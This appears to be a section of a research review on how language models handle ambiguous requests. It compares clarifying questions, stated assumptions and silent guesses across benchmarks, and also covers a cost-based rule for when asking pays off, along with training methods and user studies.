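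Dutta and colleagues counted three kinds of error. A wrong assumption is a preference the user had to correct because the model hadn't asked about it. A repeated question is about something the model had already asked or the user had already settled. An irrelevant question is about something that isn't on the user's list. Irrelevant questions count for less early in a conversation. For example, if a request has two readings that differ on one point, an irrelevant question counts as half an error before the user settles that point and as a full error afterward.

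The researchers used ambiguous questions from AmbigQA and ambiguous requests for database queries and charts, with a separate conversation for each reading. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mostly answered at once when the prompt didn't mention ambiguity. They averaged 0.88 and 0.81 wrong assumptions per conversation on AmbigQA. Only 30.5% and 31.8% of their conversations were free of all three kinds of error.

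The design of the test almost guarantees such low percentages. AmbigQA supplied 1,142 questions, which became 3,649 conversations. A model that always answers with a single reading can satisfy only one of the simulated users who ask the same question, so at most about 31% of its conversations can be free of errors. Both models scored close to that. Real users aren't spread evenly over the readings. If nine out of ten people who ask about Clay Matthews mean the son, a model that always picks the son will be right nine times out of ten.

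The researchers then gave GPT-5.4 other instructions. In one version of the prompt, they warned the model that the requests would be ambiguous and told it to ask about every ambiguity and assume nothing. They wrote another version, the tuned prompt, with help from a coding agent that reviewed 600 earlier conversations and their errors. All figures except the last column are averages per conversation.

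| Task and instructions | Turns | Wrong assumptions | Repeated questions | Irrelevant questions | Error-free conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA, no instructions | 1.90 | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 31.8% |
| AmbigQA, always ask | 4.20 | 0.28 | 1.83 | 0.91 | 24.6% |
| AmbigQA, tuned prompt | 2.10 | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 39.5% |
| Databases, no instructions | 1.84 | 0.89 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 36.0% |
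| Databases, always ask | 3.33 | 0.34 | 0.99 | 1.64 | 17.4% |
| Databases, tuned prompt | 2.00 | 0.68 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 44.8% |
| Charts, no instructions | 1.83 | 1.16 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 19.9% |
| Charts, always ask | 2.30 | 0.73 | 0.08 | 0.60 | 29.6% |
| Charts, tuned prompt | 2.05 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 32.0% |

On AmbigQA, telling GPT-5.4 to ask prevented about two thirds of the wrong assumptions but more than doubled the length of the conversations. Many of the extra questions were unnecessary. Models sometimes asked users to confirm a meaning they had already worked out, or asked about finer details of a point the user had settled. Charts were an exception, because telling models to always ask produced more error-free conversations than giving them no instructions. A chart request comes with a table, and its columns limit what there is to ask about.

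Some of the questions marked irrelevant may have been reasonable. The lists of preferences come from the readings recorded in each dataset, so a question about a real ambiguity that the dataset missed counts against the model.

The tuned prompt gave the highest share of error-free conversations on all three tasks. Its eight rules include asking everything in one message, treating the user's reply as final and not defaulting to the best-known reading. It also states that the requests are ambiguous, which the prompt without instructions didn't, so the rules may not account for all of the improvement. The test contained no clear requests, so it didn't measure how often the tuned prompt would lead a model to ask an unnecessary question.

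The experiment probably understates the harm of a wrong guess. The simulated user noticed and corrected every wrong answer, whereas a real user who gets the number 91.5 can't tell that it belongs to the wrong player. The count of wrong assumptions also doesn't distinguish silent guesses from stated assumptions. The AmbigQA prompt included an instruction to mention any assumptions, while the database and chart prompts included an instruction not to explain anything. Dutta and colleagues didn't test responses with several answers, and they argue that each answer would be a separate assumption.

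### When the answer is a long report

A wrong assumption wastes more of the user's time when the model does a lot of work before anyone can check it. Deep research agents, for example, run many searches and write a long report with citations. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studies what three of these agents do when a question lacks important information. The agents are DR Tulu, Tongyi DeepResearch, and GPT-5.4 with DR Tulu's search tools.

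To learn what people leave out of their questions, the researchers asked three junior scientists to use DR Tulu for their own work and to rephrase any question that got an unsatisfactory answer. In 176 cases, the final question contained information missing from the first. It added a limit on the scope, such as a period or a population, in 45% of these cases, a technical term in 37%, and a preference about the answer in 33%. The researchers then removed the same kinds of information from questions in three existing tests.

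GPT-5.4 mini sorted the agents' responses into three groups, and its labels almost always matched the researchers' own on a sample of 192. The table shows what the agents did when all three kinds of information were missing. Each range gives the lowest and highest result among the three tests.

| Agent | Asked the user | Stated an assumption | Showed no awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 12.6–18.1% | 7.6–32.6% | 54.7–74.3% |
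| DR Tulu | 0.2–1.0% | 12.6–51.0% | 48.0–87.2% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.5–2.0% | 6.0–18.0% | 80.0–92.8% |

When only one kind of information was missing, no agent asked in more than 9.5% of cases on any test.

The missing information made the reports much less useful. The researchers graded each report by how well it answered the original, complete question. On one test, GPT-5.4's average score fell from 0.61 to 0.22 when all three kinds of information were missing. The citations stayed about as accurate, so a user could get a well-sourced report on the wrong subject.

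Showing no awareness isn't always a mistake, though. One original question asked about using inhaled tranexamic acid to treat bleeding after a tonsillectomy. When the mention of tonsils was removed, the question still made sense but was broader. DR Tulu wrote mostly about patients who cough up blood, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. No agent could have worked out that the user meant tonsillectomies, but DR Tulu could have begun by listing the kinds of bleeding its report covered.

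In three of the four conditions, reports that stated an assumption lost more quality than reports that didn't acknowledge that the question was unclear. Stating the assumption may not have caused the loss. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may recognize the problem mainly when a question is very unclear, and any guess is likely to fail on such questions. In one case, the researchers replaced the name of a fungus species with "a fungus". DR Tulu's report said it would cover two kinds of organism, and its score fell from 0.75 to 0.25. The main benefit of stating an assumption is that a user can correct it, but the scores don't reflect this because no user was involved.

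### Which reading a model chooses

Models also tend to guess the same kinds of reading. The database requests that Dutta and colleagues used come from AMBROSIA, a dataset that Saparina and Lapata presented in 2024 in *A Benchmark for Parsing Ambiguous Questions into Database Queries*. It has 1,277 ambiguous questions, each with two or three readings, and Saparina and Lapata generated the databases so that each reading gives a different result. They told several models that a question might be ambiguous and asked for a query for every reading. The best model, Llama 3 70B, produced all the right queries for only 1.9% of the ambiguous questions.

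When it got at least one query right, the reading it chose was highly predictable:

- For questions like "What activities does each gym offer?", 83.5% of its correct queries gave a separate list for each gym, and the rest gave only the activities that all the gyms share.
- For requests like the one for screenwriters and editors "on a work-for-hire", 98.2% applied the contract type to both professions.
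- For questions like who issued a certificate of deposit, where the answer could be the bank, the branch or both, 83.5% gave only one of them.

The second figure may exaggerate the preference. Llama 3 70B got only 24% of the clear questions of that type right, so it may sometimes have attempted the other reading and failed to write a working query.

When a model strongly favors one reading, users who meant something else keep getting the wrong result. For example, a manager who wants to know which classes all the gyms have in common will keep getting a separate list for each gym. Running the model several times may not help. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* reports that when Qwen3 4B answered each ambiguous AMBROSIA question ten times, the ten answers to a question never included all its correct readings.

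### Training a model to give several answers

One approach is to let a model list the readings it prefers, then add the ones it missed. *Disambiguate First Parse Later* (Saparina and Lapata, 2025) gives the example "return the rating of each hotel", where a rating can be a number of stars or a score from guests. Llama 3.1 8B listed the readings it could find, a second model trained for this purpose added any that were missing, and a third wrote a query for each reading. On requests similar to the training examples, adding the missing readings raised the share of requests with every reading covered from 26.0% to 53.2%. On AMBROSIA, which has other kinds of ambiguity, the share rose only from 16.9% to 18.8%.

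*Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* describes how to train a single model to reason about what the user might mean and then write up to five answers, each labelled with its interpretation. For a request to show horror films and thrillers with a budget of 20 million, one database query would have the label "Budget applies to both genres" and another "Budget applies only to thrillers". Many users need these labels because they can't tell from the code which query they want.

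The training method is reinforcement learning. The model writes 16 responses to each request, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. For an ambiguous request, the score is recall, the share of the right answers that the model gave. For a clear request, it is precision, the share of the model's answers that were right.

If a request has two right answers and the model gives both along with a wrong one, its recall is 2/2, so the wrong answer doesn't lower its score. If the model gives three answers to a clear request and only one is right, its precision is 1/3. The model therefore learns to list many readings of ambiguous requests and few of clear ones. Training requires only the right answers, so nobody has to write out the readings.

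Clear requests are more common in the training data, so the researchers repeated the ambiguous ones until they outnumbered the clear ones three to one. Without this repetition, the model mostly learned to give a single answer, so it covered every reading for only 9.2% of ambiguous AMBROSIA questions instead of 74.1%.

The table compares the trained model with others that got the same instructions to list readings.

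| Model | Ambiguous questions: every reading covered | Clear questions: right answer included | Clear questions: share of answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, before training | 3.8% | 22.0% | 18.8% |
| Qwen3 4B, after training | 74.1% | 88.7% | 74.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.5% | 75.1% | 51.8% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 16.0% | 82.2% | 53.8% |

The small model had trained on about 3,400 other AMBROSIA examples, which helps with the style of the databases as well as with the ambiguity. A fairer test is a collection of database questions that it hadn't trained on. There it covered every reading for 49.1% of the questions, compared with 38.2% for the best model not trained for the task, a version of Qwen3 with almost 60 times as many parameters. This suggests that a good part of the skill carries over to new questions.

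Results were weaker for questions about a passage of text. A version of the model trained on such questions covered every reading for 61.0% of the ambiguous ones. But on clear questions, only 40.7% of its answers were right, so users would often get answers they didn't need. The model can also give the same reading more than once. In a published example, four of its five readings of the request for horror films and thrillers meant the same thing. A program can remove duplicates from database answers by checking which queries return the same result.

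The paper also tested clarifying questions. The trained model asked an open question about each ambiguous AMBROSIA request, a larger model simulated the user's possible replies, and the trained model answered each one. The answers covered every reading for 63.4% of the requests, compared with 74.1% when the model listed its answers without asking. Some questions were about the wrong ambiguity, and the larger model sometimes left out a plausible reply. The lower score isn't strong evidence against asking, because the model hadn't been trained to write clarifying questions.

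A list of answers works best when there are only a few readings. About 7% of AmbigQA questions have more than five, and one has 41. The paper suggests combining the two approaches by offering the likely readings as options and letting the user write in another if none fits.

### Rewriting the prompt before answering

Software can also try to remove the ambiguity before the main model receives the prompt. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Model Helps Resolve Semantic Ambiguity of LLM Prompt*, propose a method called DisambiguSLM, in which a small, cheap model does this in three steps:

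1. It marks the unclear points in the prompt, such as a pronoun with no obvious referent or a missing assumption.
2. Two copies of the small model independently explain each point. If a program finds the two explanations similar enough, it joins them together. If not, the small model has to combine them into a single explanation that removes the conflict.
3. The small model turns the explanations into a clear summary, which the main model receives together with the original prompt.

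With Llama 3.2 1B as the small model, the method raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy on the Winograd sentences from 72.4% to 85.2%, and its average over five tests from 61.6% to 68.6%. It also made the answers more consistent. When GPT-4o mini answered each Winograd question five times, its answers differed on 7.8% of the questions, down from 21.5% without the method.

Every question in these tests has one correct answer, so settling on a single reading was always the right approach. Even when the researchers had GPT-4o mini make some questions more ambiguous, it had to keep the correct answer the same. The tests therefore can't show what happens when a user could mean either of two things.

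In one example from the paper, Company B starts with $2,000 and receives $300 from Company A. "Later, Company B invests 20% of it into R&D." How much money does Company B have left? Huang and colleagues treat the $300 as the correct referent of "it", so the company invests $60 and has $2,240 left. But "it" could also refer to all of Company B's money, in which case the company invests 20% of $2,300, or $460, and has $1,840 left. A small model that settles on the $300 would make the main model's answer more consistent but no more likely to match what the user meant.

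The user takes no part in this process and may not see the added explanation, so the result can be a silent guess by a weaker model. The guess would also be harder to notice, because methods that detect ambiguity by checking whether answers vary would find less variation. Showing the user the rewritten prompt would reduce this risk by turning the guess into a stated assumption.

### What people do

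People also often guess what an unclear reference means. Madge and colleagues studied 100 of the Minecraft conversations in which an architect tells a builder what to make. The conversations contain 182 clarifying questions and 218 requests for confirmation. The researchers also identified 40 ambiguous references to earlier remarks or to things in the game. Only one of these came close to being the subject of a later clarifying question. Builders usually picked a reading and started building.

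Builders asked about the task instead. Typical questions were "Are we repeating the structure?" and "both sides or just this one?" A builder who spots a pattern early can save the architect several instructions. Builders also often placed some blocks and then asked "like that?", which Madge and colleagues never saw the models do.

The researchers gave language models the same conversations up to a chosen point and compared the models' responses with what the human builder had done. The models asked about unclear references more often than people did, but asked about the task less often. For example, when the architect mentioned "the previous one", a model asked whether this meant a certain green block or the stack near the center. The human builder had guessed wrong. In another conversation, the architect wanted "the same thing on the other side". A model asked how to mirror the blocks, but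 the human builder went ahead without asking and later had to redo much of the work.

The models included Llama 2 13B, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-R1, which are old by current standards. Models that reasoned before responding asked more questions, and more relevant ones, though only one person judged relevance. The comparison shows that models can ask about an unclear reference, but not that they do so reliably.

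This also doesn't mean that models should guess as freely as people do. The architect can watch the blocks appear and see at once how the builder understood the instruction. By asking "like that?", the builder invites the architect to point out a mistake, and moving a few blocks usually fixes it. In practice, such a guess works much like a stated assumption. But somebody who asks a model about Clay Matthews and gets only a number can't see which player the model chose.

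## When a clarifying question is worth its cost

Suppose a model's best guess about what a user means is right with probability p. A wrong guess costs the user L minutes, and a clarifying question takes c minutes to read and answer. If the model guesses, the user loses on average

(1 − p) × L

minutes. If it asks, the user loses c minutes whatever the reply. Asking is therefore better when

(1 − p) × L > c

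If a model's guess is 80% likely to be right and a clarifying question takes one minute, guessing and asking break even when a wrong guess wastes five minutes. If a wrong guess wastes only two minutes, guessing loses 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 minutes on average, so the model should guess. If a wrong guess wastes ten minutes, guessing loses two minutes on average, so the model should ask.

The same rule can be written as a level of confidence below which the model should ask:

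p < 1 − c / L

A one-minute question is worth asking when the model's confidence is below 50% if a mistake would waste two minutes, or below 90% if it would waste ten, so no single confidence threshold suits every request. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, compared this kind of calculation with thresholds they tuned by hand for each task. The tasks included guessing an animal, where a right answer was worth 1 point, and diagnosing a disease, where it was worth 10. With GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the calculation did at least as well as the best hand-tuned method in 18 of 20 conditions.

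### What the rule assumes

The rule assumes that the user knows the answer and that the answer settles the matter. If this is true only with probability r, asking is worthwhile when

r × (1 − p) × L > c

In the example with the ten-minute mistake, a question that works only half the time saves an average of one minute instead of two. The question also takes up one minute, so the model might as well guess.

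The model also has to be able to do the task once the user's meaning is clear. Asking which Clay Matthews the user means is pointless if the model can't correctly give either player's total. Only errors that a clarification would prevent count toward 1 − p.

The loss L depends on what happens after a wrong guess. Suppose the user always notices the mistake and can correct it in one minute. Guessing then takes an extra minute only when the guess is wrong, or 0.2 minutes on average, while asking takes an extra minute every time. Asking first therefore can't save time, however ambiguous the prompt is.

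*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, a method that accounts for the user's ability to correct a wrong guess. A model lists what the user might want and gives each possibility a weight. It then simulates the user's reply to a question and the user's correction of a guess, and asks only if asking has the higher expected value. In a test on ambiguous questions with Llama 3.1 8B, when the simulated user could correct wrong answers, REVOIR asked fewer questions than the other methods and needed fewer questions and corrections in total. However, the simulated user knew which answer was right. A real user who can't tell would not know to correct a wrong answer, and relying on it would do much more harm than losing a minute to a correction.

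### Choosing the first question

When a prompt has several unclear phrases, the model also has to decide which to ask about first. In the invented example of the man and the bank, a model that guesses both readings at once does best by picking an ordinary man at a financial bank, which is right 60% of the time.

Suppose the model asks who the man is. There is a 20% chance that he is a robber. The bank must then be a financial one, so no second question is needed. There is an 80% chance that he is an ordinary man, and the best guess about the bank is then right 75% of the time. Overall, the model is right with probability

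0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.8

so one question raises its chances from 60% to 80%.

Asking about the bank instead gives the same result. If it is a riverbank, the man can't be a robber, and if it is a financial bank, he is an ordinary man 75% of the time. Since the two questions are equally useful, the model should ask whichever is easier for the user to answer. It could also offer all three combinations as options in one question, which would resolve both ambiguities if the user doesn't mind reading a longer question.

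Dong and colleagues give the general rule. Let V be the expected value of the best action given what the model knows now, and V(y) the same value after the user gives the answer y. The net value of a question is

Σ P(y) × V(y) − V − c

where the sum runs over the possible answers. The model asks the question with the highest net value, or acts if no question has a positive one. For the man and the bank, with a one-minute question, the net value is 0.2 × L − 1 minutes, so the first question is worth asking if a mistake costs more than five minutes.

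This calculation looks only one question ahead, which can be shortsighted. Suppose a mistake costs 4.8 minutes:

| Strategy | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Guess immediately | 0.4 × 4.8 = 1.92 minutes |
| Ask one question, then guess | 1 + 0.2 × 4.8 = 1.96 minutes |
| Ask a second question if the first leaves doubt | 1 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8 minutes |

A model that considers one question at a time may guess when it would do better to ask as many questions as necessary. A first question can be worth asking even if its answer is of little use alone, because it can make the next question useful or unnecessary. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge that REVOIR considers only one question at a time.

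Several methods choose questions by a different standard, expected information gain, which is the average amount by which a reply reduces entropy. *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (2025) applies it to possible solutions, *CLAIM* (2026) to the model's answers, and *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) to the user's goal. But entropy doesn't measure how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose a user asks an agent to format a confidential report and send it to Alex. The agent is 90% sure which of two Alexes the user means and has no idea whether the headings should be blue or black. Asking about the color removes one bit of uncertainty and asking about Alex only 0.47 bits, but the agent should ask about Alex.

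A question also has no value if its answer changes neither what the model believes nor what it should do, as *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) points out.

In experiments by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, a version of REVOIR that maximized information gain was about as accurate as the original with GPT-5.4 mini. But that version and a method based on an entropy threshold asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions as the original. On simulated kitchen tasks, where the user had unstated preferences such as non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR.

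In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) study image requests, where a model could ask a practically unlimited number of questions. For a picture of a family at breakfast, it could ask about the food or the table, and the table matters more if the picture is for a furniture catalog. They removed details from long image descriptions and trained Qwen3 8B to recover as much of the missing information as possible by asking a simulated user. They then had 76 people try to reproduce reference images in 456 sessions. With the trained model, people got closer to the reference image, answered fewer questions and spent less time.

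### INTENT-SIM

The rule requires a probability for each reading, which a model doesn't normally report. Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Clarify When Necessary*, propose a way to estimate these probabilities, called INTENT-SIM:

1. The model writes a clarifying question about the prompt.
2. It plays the user and answers the question ten times.
3. A second model groups the replies that mean the same thing.
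4. A program calculates the entropy of the groups. The model asks the real user only if the entropy is above a threshold.

For the sentence "There, on the trunk", 60% of the simulated users meant the back of a car and 40% meant a large box, which gives an entropy of 0.97 bits. For a question about how many Grammy Awards Whitney Houston has, 80% meant awards won and 20% meant nominations, which gives 0.72 bits. With a threshold of 0.8 bits, the model would ask what "trunk" means, but would guess that the Grammy question is about awards won.

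This is sensible if a mistake wastes about four minutes and a question takes one, because guessing would lose an average of 1.6 minutes on the trunk and 0.8 on the awards. If a mistake wastes ten minutes, both questions are worth asking and the threshold is too high. In their tests, Zhang and Choi avoided choosing a fixed threshold by letting each method ask about a set share of the prompts, such as the 10% with the highest scores.

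The experiments tested GPT-3 and two Llama 2 models on translation, questions from AmbigQA, and sentence pairs from AmbiEnt. The table gives the AUROC for identifying prompts where clarification would improve the model's answer. Random guessing scores 0.5.

| Task and model | INTENT-SIM | Best of three other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Translation, GPT-3 | 0.512 | 0.547 |
| AmbiEnt, Llama 2 7B | 0.531 | 0.477 |
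| AmbiEnt, Llama 2 13B | 0.544 | 0.526 |
| AmbigQA, GPT-3 | 0.628 | 0.625 |
| AmbigQA, Llama 2 7B | 0.501 | 0.532 |
| AmbigQA, Llama 2 13B | 0.570 | 0.552 |

INTENT-SIM came first in four of the six settings, but mostly by small margins, and none of the methods was much better than guessing. Its best result was with GPT-3 on AmbigQA, where asking for clarification on 30% of the questions brought 49% of the improvement that would have come from asking for it on all of them. Measuring the entropy of the model's answers, without simulating any users, did exactly as well.

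The models are old, and newer ones may imitate users better. The idea depends on that imitation, because a model that always misses the "riverbank" meaning of "bank" when reading a prompt will probably also miss it when imitating the user.

### Software agents with incomplete instructions

Wrong guesses are especially harmful on long tasks, such as fixing software. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 500 reports of problems in Python software. GPT-4o rewrote each report as a short summary, omitting most of the details. The agents got the full report, only the summary, or the summary and a chance to question a simulated user who had the full report.

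When the researchers required the agents to ask, all six models solved significantly more problems than with the summary alone, by up to 74%. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with the full report, while Llama 3.1 70B reached only 54% of its own. The questions didn't save work, though. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 75 steps when it could ask and 65 when it couldn't.

The agents hardly ever asked questions unless the prompt mentioned that they could. In another experiment, the researchers gave them either a full report or a summary. A neutral prompt said they could ask if anything was unclear, and a stronger one said asking was critical to success. The table shows how often each model asked.

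| Model | Neutral prompt: summary | Neutral prompt: full report | Strong prompt: summary | Strong prompt: full report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 8% | 82% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19% | 0% | 90% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3% | 0% | 34% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 69% | 30% | 6% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% | 46% | 94% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Only Claude Sonnet 4 asked about most of the summaries but few of the full reports with both prompts. The strong prompt made Llama 3.1 ask about nearly everything, while DeepSeek-V2 asked much less with the strong prompt than with the neutral one.

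The models also differed in what they asked. The Claude Sonnet models usually explored the code first and then asked about things they couldn't find there, averaging about four questions. Qwen 3 Coder, when required to ask, averaged six and often asked about details that were in the code. A question wastes the user's time if the model can easily look up the answer.

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, tried to train a model to ask fewer and better questions about such reports. They first estimated which kinds of missing information were most closely associated with failure. Error messages and similar evidence of what went wrong ranked highest, although the ranking was uncertain. They then trained Qwen3 8B with a reward that had four equal parts. A set of questions scored higher if the report didn't already answer them and if they were specific to the report,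 answerable by the user, and about information that mattered.

The resulting model, CLARITI, asked its questions before a separate agent started work. The researchers compared it with other models on 250 incomplete reports.

| Who asked the questions | Problems solved | Average number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
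| Nobody, but the agent had the full report | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI and GPT-5 did about equally well, with a difference of only three problems. But CLARITI asked 41% fewer questions, and 26% of its questions were about error information, compared with 10% of GPT-5's.

CLARITI's questions raised the success rate by 14.4 percentage points. If a failed attempt wastes an hour of the user's time, the questions save 0.144 × 60 = 8.6 minutes on average, so they are worth asking if the user can answer all three in less time than that.

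Asking more questions often didn't help. As the number increased, success leveled off and users could answer a smaller share of them. A user whose program has just crashed can easily share the stack trace, but few users could describe the order in which the program's internal components run. Questions that users can't answer waste time and may also do harm by adding useless text to the agent's instructions. When the researchers left answerability out of the reward, the agent solved only 24.4% of the problems, barely more than it solved without asking any questions.

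Even CLARITI's questions were answerable only 37% of the time. The researchers counted a question as answerable if the full report contained the answer, and real users may know things they didn't write down. The users in both studies were also simulated, so they never got tired of answering.

### Vague, contradictory and unhelpful replies

Users don't always reply clearly to a clarifying question. For *ClarifyMT-Bench*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025) wrote 6,120 conversations, six for each of 1,020 ambiguous requests. Across the six, a simulated user gave a precise, vague, off-topic, contradictory or factually wrong reply to a clarifying question, or refused to answer it. The model then had to either ask again or answer the request. Luo and colleagues counted answering as correct after a precise reply or a refusal, and asking again as correct after any other reply. The table shows how often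 five of the ten models tested made the right choice.

| Model | Precise | Vague | Contradictory | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 69.2% | 81.9% | 82.0% | 40.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 36.8% | 94.8% | 91.9% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.7% | 95.5% | 97.4% | 14.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70.4% | 85.1% | 88.7% | 39.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 96.6% | 36.5% | 42.4% | 72.9% |

Luo and colleagues conclude that models tend to answer too early. This fits Qwen 2.5 7B, but most of the other models kept asking questions after a reply when they should have answered. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked again after 85.5% of users' refusals to clarify. Under the cost rule, the model should state an assumption and continue after a refusal, because the chance of a useful reply is then close to zero.

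A second clarifying question is easier to justify when the user answered the first one precisely. If a user wants help with a report and names the topic when asked, the model may reasonably ask how long the report should be.

The researchers also report that models get worse as a conversation continues. GPT-4.1, for example, scored 77.7% on the first turn and 56.9% on the second. But it made the right choice after 72.1% of replies, and multiplying that by 77.7% gives 56.0%, close to its second-turn score. The other models' scores follow the same pattern, so the second-turn score probably requires both choices to be right, which would explain much of the decline.

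ClarifyAgent, a method from the same study, has a model judge which of the six types of user it is talking to and record what information is still missing or contradictory. This raised Llama 3.1 8B's average from 71.2% to 88.4%. The test uses the same six types, which probably makes the improvement larger than it would be with real people. INTENT-SIM lowered Llama's average to 61.6% but raised Qwen 2.5 7B's from 57.9% to 59.5%.

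### Which ambiguities models ask about

A model can ask only about the ambiguities it notices. For *ClarifyCodeBench*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) removed one to three necessary details from each of 419 programming tasks. One task is to compute "the square of A + B", which could mean (A + B)² or A² + B. The researchers told the models to ask one question at a time if anything was ambiguous, and otherwise to write the program.

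The six models asked about some kinds of missing detail far more often than others. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 asked about every missing detail of numerical precision, such as the number of decimal places, and two thirds of the missing units. No model asked about more than 12.5% of missing comparison rules, such as how to break a tie. Only two models asked about order, such as whether a program should apply updates one by one or all at once. Some of these categories were small, so the exact percentages are unreliable. But the pattern makes sense, because a number without a unit looks incomplete, while a reader has to think of a tie to notice that the rule for breaking it is missing.

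Models rarely found more than one missing detail. When a task had two, the best model asked about both only 8% of the time, and when a task had three, hardly any model ever asked about all of them. The tasks required 1.65 questions on average, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 0.29 and GPT-5 asked 0.70. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked 2.22, but many were about details that weren't missing. Letting Claude Sonnet 4.5 reason first didn't make it ask more questions.

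The models may sometimes have been right not to ask, because the original tasks are public and a model may have memorized the missing detail. But that can't fully explain why they didn't ask, since every model solved fewer tasks than it did with the complete instructions. GPT-5's success rate, for instance, fell from 52.5% to 41.1%.

### Users who check less after a question

Answering a clarifying question can also change how carefully people read the response. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use an assistant for everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment or planning a trip. For half of them, the assistant asked two clarifying questions before each response. Each person received three responses, two of which broke one of the stated requirements.

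People who had answered questions were more satisfied and felt better understood. But they spent less time reviewing each response, an average of 55 seconds compared with 81 for the others, and accepted more of the faulty responses unchanged, 52% compared with 39%. They also accepted more of the correct responses, 76% compared with 61%.

Mistakes close to the subject of the assistant's question were especially easy to miss. In one task, the user needed a smart lock installed within a week, and the assistant asked whether they wanted to install it themselves. A faulty response respected that preference, but the lock would take two weeks to arrive. People accepted 60% of responses with this kind of mistake, compared with 43% of responses with a mistake in a part the assistant hadn't asked about.

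The questions may not be the only cause, because the responses that followed them also matched people's preferences better. Either way, the effect counts against asking. Suppose one response in ten contains a mistake that wastes 30 minutes if the user accepts it. An increase of 13 percentage points in acceptance then wastes an average of 0.1 × 0.13 × 30 = 0.39 minutes per response, or about 23 seconds. That roughly cancels the 26 seconds people saved by reviewing less, but if the mistake wasted several hours, the loss would be much larger than the time saved.

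## How training and developers' rules shape the choice

Models often guess even when a clarifying question would take the user only a few seconds to answer. The way developers train them may be one reason. Once a model can continue text, its developer usually has people compare replies to the same prompt. A second model, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to score replies by predicting which ones people prefer, and training then makes high-scoring replies more likely. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

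### Why rating single replies could favor guessing

*On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots* (Herlihy, Neville and colleagues, 2024) suggests that training on human ratings teaches chatbots to answer too soon. Raters usually judge one reply at a time, and an answer looks helpful right away, while a clarifying question helps only after the user replies.

Suppose a prompt has two equally likely readings, and a rater gives 1 point for an answer that fits the intended reading, 0 for one that doesn't, and 0.3 for a clarifying question. A guess then averages 0.5 points, more than the question earns. If the rater instead scored the whole conversation and deducted, say, 0.1 points for the extra exchange, asking would lead to the right answer and earn 0.9 points, while guessing would still average 0.5. Rating single replies favors guessing even more if the rater doesn't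 notice the second reading, because a guess that matches the rater's own reading gets the full point.

Herlihy and colleagues mention other possible problems. Raters can't be sure what the prompt's writer wanted, and they may like long answers that cover every possibility, while users have to read them. The prompts in the training data may also be clearer than the ones people normally write.

### What the evidence for this explanation covers

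Herlihy and colleagues used a language model to classify 600 requests from OpenAssistant, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and found that more than 23% lacked something important. GPT-4 still answered most such requests directly, which is the tendency the researchers were trying to explain.

They also tested whether asking would have helped. A simulated user wanted films that met up to four requirements but didn't always mention them all. When the request revealed at most one requirement, asking first led to much better recommendations one turn later. The questions were also shorter than the other kinds of reply. However, the simulated user always cooperated, and real users may not.

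GPT-4 could ask clarifying questions when its instructions were specific enough. Telling it to ask about important missing factors had a much larger effect than telling it to consider whether it had enough information, which changed little. But with the more effective instruction, it often asked more than three questions at once for the vaguest requests.

None of this shows that human ratings caused the habit of guessing, and Herlihy and colleagues call their explanation a conjecture. A direct test would be to train two copies of a model on the same prompts, one with ratings of single replies and the other with ratings of whole conversations. Training can change how often a model asks, as Ellinger and Groh found with unclear pronouns, but their result doesn't show which part of the original training made models guess.

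### Training on questions that the model finds ambiguous

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models to Explicitly Handle Ambiguity*, developed a method called alignment with perceived ambiguity. They point out that a model may not know enough to recognize an ambiguity. For example, a question about "the national championship" looks clear to a model that knows of only one. Their method therefore relies on the model's own view of which questions are ambiguous. It has four steps:

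1. The model answers questions from AmbigQA. The researchers set aside those it handles correctly, which for an ambiguous question means asking for clarification.
2. The model rewrites each remaining question to make it more specific. If the rewrite lowers the entropy by more than a chosen threshold, the question counts as ambiguous, whatever its label in the dataset.
3. The researchers pair each of these questions with a request for clarification, which either comes from a fixed list or is written by the model.
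4. The model trains on these pairs and on an equal number of the questions it already handled correctly.

In one example, the model rewrote "How many pages in a brave new world?" to specify the 1932 edition of Aldous Huxley's book. The matching question was which edition the user was interested in.

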